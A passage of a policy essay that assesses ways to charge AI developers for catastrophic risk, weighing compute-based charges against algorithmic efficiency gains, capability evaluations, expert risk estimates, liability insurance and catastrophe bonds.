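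A firm can also enlarge or retrain somebody else's model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a model reduces the compute needed by 20% to 76%, and they propose that regulators adjust for this. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain, of about 2%, at 14.4%. The Commission's guide is looser. A firm that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2.9 × 10^25, the resulting model has taken almost 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Yet neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, and the second has used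 just under a third of the original compute.

A corporate group can reduce its charge in the same way by having one subsidiary start the training and another finish it. This saves money only because the charge has a threshold. If every operation, starting with the first, were charged at the same rate, splitting the training would not change the total charge. A legislature that wants to keep a threshold could instead count every operation used to produce the final parameters, no matter who performed it, and treat related companies as one.

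Moving compute from training to running time is harder to stop. Reasoning models produce better answers when they work for longer or make several attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at running time usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, a developer may be able to reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 by using 100,000 to a million times more compute for each answer.

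Whether a developer saves money by training a smaller model and using more compute per answer depends on how many answers it wants. Suppose a large model takes 10^26 operations to train and 10^15 per answer. A smaller one takes 10^24 to train but needs 300 times as many operations to give an equally good answer. The smaller model uses less compute overall until it has given about 330 million answers. If every operation costs the same, and the authority charges $1 million per 10^25 training operations, the break-even point rises to about 380 million. A company serving the public would still train the large model. A company that wanted a few million difficult answers for its own research, or for a hacking campaign, would train the small one and avoid 99% of the charge.

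*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains from more running compute level off unless engineers do substantial research, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider running compute too. Counting only training compute already leaves out a large share of the total if *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* is right that the ratio of training to running compute is about 1 to 4. But if running compute were included, the total would depend partly on how people use the model, and it would no longer be known before release.

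Finally, a developer can train abroad. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European charge on computing done in Europe would miss most computing. Charging every company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, would cover many of the training runs done abroad. It would not cover a foreign company that used its model only internally, although an accident there could still harm Europeans.

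### Checking the total

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare these records with what developers report. The records give only an upper limit on training compute, since a customer may also use its chips to run finished models, and that limit can be far above the true figure. In July 2024 the AI company xAI had 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for a dozen training runs of 10^26. Thousands of chips working together over a fast network for months suggest training, though this evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm.

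Small understatements would be difficult to catch. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, Erben and colleagues would treat a disagreement between the two counting methods as evidence of a breach only if it exceeded a factor of ten. Understating compute by 30% would fall well below that threshold, so every firm could save 30% of a charge this way.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stricter system. Data centres would record what their chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The data centre would have to show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few to hide a large training run. A tax authority could adapt this by taxing unexplained chip-hours as training, which would give developers a reason to keep good records.

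Scher and Thiergart warn that most of their mechanisms need years of development, and that a developer could spread a training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Identity checks at data centres may not help much, because proposals for them generally exempt customers below a compute threshold, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out. But Scher and Thiergart were considering governments that cheat on treaties. A tax authority dealing with a few domestic companies has an easier task, since it can demand invoices and protect employees who report fraud.

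### What a higher price for compute does to safety

A charge on compute rewards anything that reduces compute, including better algorithms. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the operations, its bill halves but the model is just as dangerous. A petrol tax likewise encourages more efficient engines, but those reduce harm because they burn less petrol. A more efficient training method, however, can increase harm, because it may spread and let more developers build dangerous models. Erben and colleagues already expect thresholds to push research towards methods that use less compute.

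The strength of this incentive depends on the rate. At $1 million per 10^25 operations, the charge adds about 14% to the cost of computing, which developers already have good reason to reduce. But that rate is probably far too low to reflect catastrophic risk. In Weil's example, the expected external harm was $2 billion. If training that system took 10^26 operations, a charge equal to the harm would be almost 30 times the cost of the computing, and saving operations would become one of the most profitable things a developer could do.

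Making compute expensive might still help if it slowed everyone down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a firm more likely to win a prize, and more safety makes a disaster, which would hurt them all, less likely. In the model,

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

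safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

where "safety" is the odds that the firm causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive the firm is, α and β how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the firms are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

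Suppose a price rise makes every firm halve both kinds of spending. Safety is then multiplied by (1/2)^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, odds of 20 to 1 against a disaster improve to about 28 to 1, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to about 17 to 1, because the cut in safety work lowers safety more than building weaker systems raises it.

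Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which helpful and harmless chatbots improved similarly with size, and take this as a case where cheaper compute might improve safety, but it is thin evidence about catastrophes. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, without proving them in general. They also assume that compute is the only input and that firms can't enter or leave the race.

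A charge on training also differs from a higher price for all compute. If the count includes only operations that shape the final model, the developer pays no charge on the compute it uses to test that model for dangerous behaviour. This makes performance more expensive relative to such testing, which in the formal model probably favours safety whenever θ is above zero. Training a model to behave safely would still incur the charge. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it can also make a model more capable.

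Uneven coverage could undo the benefit. A charge that misses some firms is equivalent to charging every firm and subsidising the ones it misses. If those firms are behind, the charge brings them closer to the leader. In the model this is dangerous when θ is high, because closely matched firms cut back on safety to win. A high θ is also when a charge on every firm would do the most good.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly finds that pauses and rules that reserve a share of compute for research can raise or lower risk, depending on how productive safety research turns out to be. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only changes how long the world spends at each level of capability.

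Jensen's own summary of the pricing model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. Taxes or subsidies that depend on what a developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

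## How algorithmic efficiency erodes a compute-based charge

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Under a charge on training compute, the bill for a given level of danger therefore falls over time, even if nobody is trying to avoid it. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed at the start.

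Suppose it currently takes 10^26 operations to train a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, and the government charges $1 million per 10^25 operations with no threshold. The first developer to build such a model owes $10 million. Later developers owe less for models that are just as dangerous. The table shows how much less for three values of g, all within the range of published estimates.

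| g | Bill after one year | Bill after two years | Time until the compute falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.3 million | $1.1 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 | $1 million | $100,000 | 1 year |
| 60 | $170,000 | $2,800 | 7 months |

If the law also had a threshold of 10^25 operations, developers would owe nothing after the time in the last column.

Algorithmic progress reduces the cost of training a given model as well as the charge on it. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, two years of tenfold annual progress would cut the cost of training a model that now needs that much compute to $700,000, even if chips got no cheaper. The charge would fall to almost nothing just as many more organisations became able to afford to train the model.

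At the frontier, bills rise instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the leader's bill would rise from $10 million to about $168 million in two years. But each operation also achieves more. If g is 3, the leader's new model is as capable as one trained by the old methods with about 150 times the original compute, and if g is 10, with about 1,700 times. A training run of a given size is therefore more dangerous than it was two years earlier, but the developer pays the same charge for it.

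The leading developer's charge can even fall while its models improve. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training (the stages after pre-training) with a smaller model, according to an article listed on the *AI software progress* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Yet GPT-5 was the larger advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

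### Estimating g

Researchers have to infer g from the models that developers release. For each model they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of capability. Developers often keep the compute secret. New models also soon get nearly everything right on most tests, so few tests can measure progress over a long period.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. This became the standard estimate, but it is now mostly of historical interest because the data end in 2023 and the study covers only pre-training. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any one date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this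 could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts in a later review, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that the criticism may be devastating.

Aaron Scher's estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) is much higher. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several levels of capability, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute. The average of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. These figures measure catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already achieved. This is the right quantity for the bills in the table. Scher's own forecast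 for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

Trends estimated from only a few models are unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year, and Ho reasonably treats the comparison as an outlier.

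Ho and colleagues use an equation instead:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation with one recipe at several sizes, and it averages 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

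That figure depends heavily on k, because if compute adds little capability, better methods must account for most of the improvement. Using only the Llama 2 models gives g = 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives g = 20. After two years, the $10 million bill would be $625,000 in the first case and $25,000 in the second. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

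Ho's review compares the published estimates. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability, including post-training, falls 10-fold each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy. Over two years, the compute needed would fall 4-fold at the low end of that interval and 2,500-fold at the high end.

Some of the disagreement is about which gains to count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to using the chips more efficiently, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. On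 that breakdown, a charge on operations for a model of this capability would have fallen about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, far slower than the 600-fold fall in cost suggests.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the algorithmic efficiency of running a model improves about threefold a year. This figure is easily confused with the older threefold estimate for training, but it measures a different quantity and doesn't confirm that estimate.

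### Faster progress at Anthropic

Recent evidence suggests that g is rising. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

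METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

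METR measured the growth of a capability score, not g, but the equation from Ho and colleagues roughly connects the two. On their scale the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, with roughly 0.3 of that from better methods and the rest from more compute. If the contribution from compute stays the same and better methods account for all of the acceleration, a pace 1.4 times as fast would raise g from 6 to about 20, and a doubled pace would raise it to about 150. These aren't forecasts, because k may have changed and Anthropic uses its own version of the capability index. But they show that a compute charge is sensitive to the pace of improvement, because g grows exponentially with that pace. An acceleration that experts can barely agree on could therefore make last year's estimate of g useless.

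METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. In one model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

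so doubling the compute for experiments, with no change in labour, raises the pace by 37%.

Erben and colleagues recommend a rule that excludes abandoned experiments from a model's training compute. A developer could therefore use untaxed compute to look for methods that reduce the compute needed for the taxed run. Counting experiments would remove that advantage and might slow efficiency gains, but the authority would then also be charging for research, including safety research.

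### Effective compute as a repair

Trout's programme would charge for effective compute, which in principle solves the problem. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase in effective compute between two models as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms available when the older one was developed, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times that of the older model.

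Under a charge adjusted for algorithmic progress, a later developer that reached the old capability with 10^24 operations, after two years in which efficiency rose tenfold a year, would have its operation count multiplied by 100. It would owe $10 million, the same as the first developer.

The multiplier is hard to find because the definition refers to a training run that nobody has carried out. If g is 10, matching a new model of 10^26 operations with two-year-old methods would take 10^28 operations, or about $7 billion of computing at Heim and Koessler's price. An agency will not pay for that, so it will have to extrapolate from smaller experiments or rely on the kind of estimates described above.

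An error in g compounds each year. If the agency assumes that g is 3 when it is really 10, then after two years it multiplies the follower's 10^24 operations by 9 instead of 100, so its index is 11-fold too low. It bills the follower $900,000 instead of $10 million, or nothing at all if there is a threshold of 10^25. The opposite mistake is just as large. If the agency assumes 10 and the true value is 3, the follower needs 1.1 × 10^25 operations and owes $111 million instead of $10 million. Even if the agency used Ho's best guess of 10, it could be wrong by a factor of 25 in either direction after two years if the true value were at one end of Ho's interval.

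Trout's repeated expert surveys would stop an error in the forecast from compounding, provided the experts can tell how much algorithmic efficiency has improved since the last survey.

#### Why one factor can't be right for everybody

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models using LSTMs, a design from before 2017, and Transformers, the design nearly all developers now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, no single number describes how much more efficient it is. If an agency measured the factor at the higher level of performance and applied it to a developer working at the lower one, it would bill that developer for nearly four times its actual effective compute.

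Most of the other changes tested, such as different ways of normalising the numbers inside a network, gave modest gains that didn't appear to depend on scale. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the changes together account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a later correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of training text. With a tiny budget of 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold. Large developers have therefore gained far more from the same discoveries than small developers have.

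The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. If developers trained the same improved kind of Transformer every year, increasing the budget but changing nothing else, their efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both measurements would be correct, but an agency that used the LSTM as its reference would raise the multiplier by 63% every year, although nobody had improved a method. A more recent reference would reduce this problem, but the agency would have to replace it from time to time, and each replacement would change everyone's bill.

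The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the figures for large budgets are extrapolations. The experiments also included no innovations after 2023 and didn't test better training data, which Ho considers responsible for much of the recent progress. Ho notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and finds better data a more natural explanation than gains from scale. Even if Ho is right, a single efficiency factor wouldn't work for every developer. Companies spend billions of dollars on their own data, so two developers with the same chips and the same design can have very different efficiency. The concept also fits distilled models badly, since part of their capability comes from compute that somebody else used.

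An agency could in principle set a separate factor for each developer, based on its methods, data and scale, but it would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. A tax authority could demand such evidence by law, but it would then have to defend its bills in court without revealing how it had calculated them.

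An agency also needs access because some models are unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. An agency that tested only products on sale would be slow to notice such a change. Access still leaves some questions open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

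### Changing the rate or the threshold

A simpler fix is to multiply the rate each year by the estimated value of g. With an estimate of 10, the rate after two years would be $100 million per 10^25 operations. This is arithmetically the same as charging for effective compute with one factor for all developers, so it has the same errors. It would be especially hard on small developers: one that trained a harmless model with 10^24 operations would owe $10 million, about 14 times the cost of its computing. The leader would owe almost $17 billion if its compute had grown 4.1-fold a year. As with raw compute, a bill that grows this fast is right only if harm grows as fast.

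A higher rate also has no effect on developers below the threshold. If the threshold stayed at 10^25 operations, the follower that used 10^24 would owe nothing however high the rate was, and the authority would have no reason to know that it existed.

Lowering the threshold brings followers back into the system, but it makes monitoring much harder. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips need about a month to perform 10^26 operations. In the same time, a thousand chips can perform 10^24 and ten can perform 10^22. If g stays at 10, a threshold that follows a fixed capability falls from 10^26 to 10^24 in two years and to 10^22 in four. By then the authority would have to monitor university departments as well as the few enormous data centres it started with.

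Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the same problem for an international ban on large training runs. Governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a lasting ban would also need some restrictions on research. A charge is less fragile than a ban because it can still influence the developers who pay it even if others avoid it, but those who avoid it would gain a cost advantage.

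The results from Gundlach and colleagues are mildly encouraging. If efficiency gains are smaller at small scales, the compute needed for a fixed capability will fall more slowly as that amount gets smaller, so the threshold may never have to go as low as the formula implies. That depends on how much of the progress comes from better data, which small developers may be able to buy or copy.

A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. The charge itself might be small, since a developer using 10^24 operations would owe $100,000 at the original rate, but keeping records and proving the total could easily cost more than that. A legislature could exempt firms with low revenue, as New York does from its heavier duties, but the exemption would also cover a start-up with a dangerous model and no customers.

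The government could instead define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example as a tenth of the compute in the largest known run. After two years of 4.1-fold annual growth, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Small developers would never come near it, and inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. But a follower that could reproduce the original dangerous model with 10^24 operations would need only 1/170 of the threshold compute. This approach makes sense if a capability becomes much less dangerous within a few years, perhaps because vaccines or computer security have improved. If the capability stays dangerous, the approach exempts everyone who waits. It also needs a rule for cases such as GPT-5, where the leading developer reduces its training compute, which would otherwise lower the threshold for everyone else.

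If the charge were not based on compute, nobody would have to estimate g. If it depended on what a model could do, a developer would owe the same for a dangerous ability however few operations it had used. Small developers with weak models would owe nothing, though they might have to pay for the tests, and the authority would examine models instead of counting chips. But the authority would lose a figure that is available before training begins.

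A capability-based charge would still require a way to identify the models that need testing. Training compute could be used for this, but as algorithms become more efficient, the compute threshold for testing would have to fall as fast as a threshold for payment would.

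## Evaluated capability as the base

Setting a charge on capability involves testing whether a finished or nearly finished model can be made to do certain dangerous things, converting the results into a score or class, and using that to estimate an expected loss. AI companies already do most of this to decide which safeguards a model needs, but they rarely estimate the loss, which the charge requires.

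### From test to score

Developers mostly test whether models can help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or act autonomously, especially by doing AI research without people. They disagree about where the danger begins. Anterola and colleagues compared the safety policies of three companies. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add enough expected harm. Anthropic dropped its cyberattack category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both completed a simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI introduced extra safeguards under its policy. Mythos Preview did better in the simulation, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A charge based on capability would need a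 single list of capability thresholds that applied to every developer.

Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, and small choices affect the result. For the biological tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer used the highest reasoning effort, allowed up to 65,536 tokens per call and ran every automated test three times. It also removed dollar signs from the answers before marking them, because the marking software would otherwise have scored the model too low. In the simulated network attack, success rises steadily each time testers multiply the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a law taxed performance without fixing the token budget, the developer could set its own score by choosing how many tokens to allow.

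GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. If the charge were $1 million for each percentage point of the success rate, OpenAI would owe $20 million and Anthropic $60 million. With only ten attempts per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview, so the true ranking could be the reverse. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier reported three completions in ten for Mythos Preview, so the later round of testing would have raised Anthropic's charge for the same model from $30 million to $60 million.

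Sorting models into classes avoids some of this false precision. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes public and private tests of biological and chemical knowledge and concludes that the model did no better than similar open models. That helps a company decide whether to release a model, but a tax authority would still have to decide what the similar models owe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes risk tiers for biological AI based on capability, who has access and how bad the consequences could be. It calls the tiers a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. A legislature could attach a charge to each tier, but it would need another basis for setting the amounts.

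### From score to expected loss

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It concludes that benchmark results are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and don't measure how likely it is to be used or how much harm its use would do. Getting from scores to expected harm therefore requires someone's judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to make statements such as "if a model scores above some level, there is a 90% chance that its expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". A list of such statements would be close to a tax schedule, since it would match scores to expected damage.

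A pilot study shows what producing even one entry involves. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists about creating and installing malware, one step in an attack on a large American company. Forecasters had estimated that a criminal group without AI would have a 25% chance of completing this step. The specialists then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve each of the five. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

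They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Anterola and colleagues report that models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so the higher range applies. If these attacks cost $1 billion a year without AI, and AI affects only this step, the model adds $600 million a year to expected losses at a 40% chance and $1.6 billion at 65%.

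Only seven specialists answered every question, and the researchers removed the answers of two people who had misread what was asked. The specialists had 15 minutes per task, and one person's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after a short discussion. But the range is wide mainly because the specialists worked in two groups that came to different views. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware work is messy, and that solving isolated puzzles is little evidence of how much a model would help with it. Running the benchmark again wouldn't settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest uplift studies instead, in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

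In the larger study, Murray and colleagues extended the same approach to nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts judged only one kind of attack, and each was asked for about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, a process that takes weeks or months. Their estimates implied a much larger increase in risk from that attack than the simulated experts' estimates did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

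In two of the nine scenarios, the figures implied that the AI systems of 2025 *reduced* expected losses, partly because the simulated experts thought that bad advice would hinder skilled attackers. A charge set directly from those figures would require the authority to pay the developers. The spread of the estimates also grew with capability in almost every scenario, so the estimates are least reliable for the models that would incur the highest charges. The method also doesn't separately model the rare, extreme losses that a catastrophe charge is meant to address.

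Anterola and colleagues use the 32-step test to estimate that a model with Mythos Preview's ability would add $67.9 billion a year of harm if anyone could use it. They describe their inputs as illustrative. The most important is the annual cost of cybercrime, which they set at $500 billion but which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result scales with that figure, so this uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Roughly $50 billion of the central estimate comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware. A charge for catastrophic risk should probably exclude these, which would leave about $18 billion. That remainder is still the total for many separate attacks, not the expected cost of one disaster.

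In the same calculation, strict vetting that cut exposure to 1.5% of the public level would reduce the added harm to about $1 billion, but the model's score would stay the same. If the charge were based on the score alone, a developer that sells only to vetted customers would pay as much as one that sells to everybody.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give any figure. An attack has several stages, and most tests cover those where the obstacle is information. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 20% to 80%. If the chance of completing everything else is one in a thousand, the overall chance rises from 0.02% to 0.08%. If it is one in a million, the increase and the correct charge are both a thousand times smaller. Existing tests provide little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)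 notes that biology benchmarks leave out many real-world difficulties, so it isn't clear what a near-perfect score implies.

Automated AI research is even harder to price because it has no single route to harm. Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on how fast AI is improving and don't try to calculate an expected loss. A legislature that wanted to charge for this capability would have to choose an amount without such a calculation.

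In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, if things carried on as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. Experts can disagree widely about such probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a charge based on the mean would be more than three times one based on the median. Neither survey ties its answers to test scores, so the results might help a government decide how much to collect in total but can't show how to divide it between models.

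### General indices

A government could avoid much of this work by charging for general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' combined scale. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this equation to 1,324 published results gives one value of C for each model, even for models that never took the same test.

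METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon agrees fairly well with C, which Ho and colleagues found accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

But the two measures would produce very different bills. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a charge proportional to the score would be 27% higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Their fitted line implies that GPT-5's time horizon is about eight times as long, so a charge per hour of time horizon would be about eight times as high. Neither measure shows which ratio is closer to the ratio of expected harm. The zero on the capability scale is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, and a different choice would change the relative sizes of the bills.

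A single number also leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predict and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Coding skill probably matters more for cyberattacks than image skill does, so a general index would undercharge some developers and overcharge others. The error could be much larger in biology. Specialised tools such as ProteinMPNN, which helps design proteins, can't answer most of the questions in a general benchmark, so their developers would owe almost nothing. The charge would also give developers little reason to remove dangerous biology from their training data, because doing so would hardly change a model's general score.

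General indices do have one advantage: a developer that made its model look mediocre to save tax would lose sales, because customers choose models partly by their general abilities. Deliberately scoring badly on a test of pathogen knowledge would lose few sales, because hardly anyone buys a model for that knowledge.

### Weil's insurance and the Catastrophic Risk Index

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the notice for a talk at Harvard, describes Gabriel Weil's proposal to scale developers' insurance requirements with potentially dangerous capabilities. The proposal also includes strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) and punitive damages.

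Insurance of this kind separates how much harm a model could do from how likely the harm is. Suppose a regulator decides that two models could each do $5 billion of damage and requires $5 billion of cover for both. An insurer might charge 0.2% a year, or $10 million, to a developer that guards its model well, and 1%, or $50 million, to one that is careless. Both developers would owe the same amount under a direct charge on capability.

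The arrangement works only if developers are legally liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that without liability, premiums will stop tracking risk. They also reject a risk tax outright because "it is not feasible to measure AI risk ex ante", meaning before the harm happens. This is a strong objection to any precise charge, but part of it applies to their own proposal. An insurer also has to estimate the risk in advance, and a regulator has to judge what each model could do. But an insurer that guesses badly loses its own money, so it has more reason than an official to look carefully.

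An insurance requirement can rise with capability only until a developer has bought all the cover that insurers will sell. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, far more than any plausible insurance policy would pay. Weil therefore relies on punitive damages to address the harm that insurance can't cover.

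Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose raising more money from investors. Developers would issue catastrophe bonds like those that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would go to pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so hard to judge, they would demand a coupon of 10% to 14% a year, which is the expected loss plus four to six times as much again. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would raise between $350 million and $500 million. That is at most half of the smallest property loss that New York's law counts as a catastrophe,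 though Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices and controls. Despite its name, the index would mostly measure how careful a developer is, not how dangerous its model is. A developer with a very capable model and excellent security could get a better rating than one with a weak model and no security. The two proposals are therefore compatible. If capability determined that a developer needed $500 million of cover, and the index moved its coupon between 10% and 14%, the best rating would save it $20 million a year compared with the worst.

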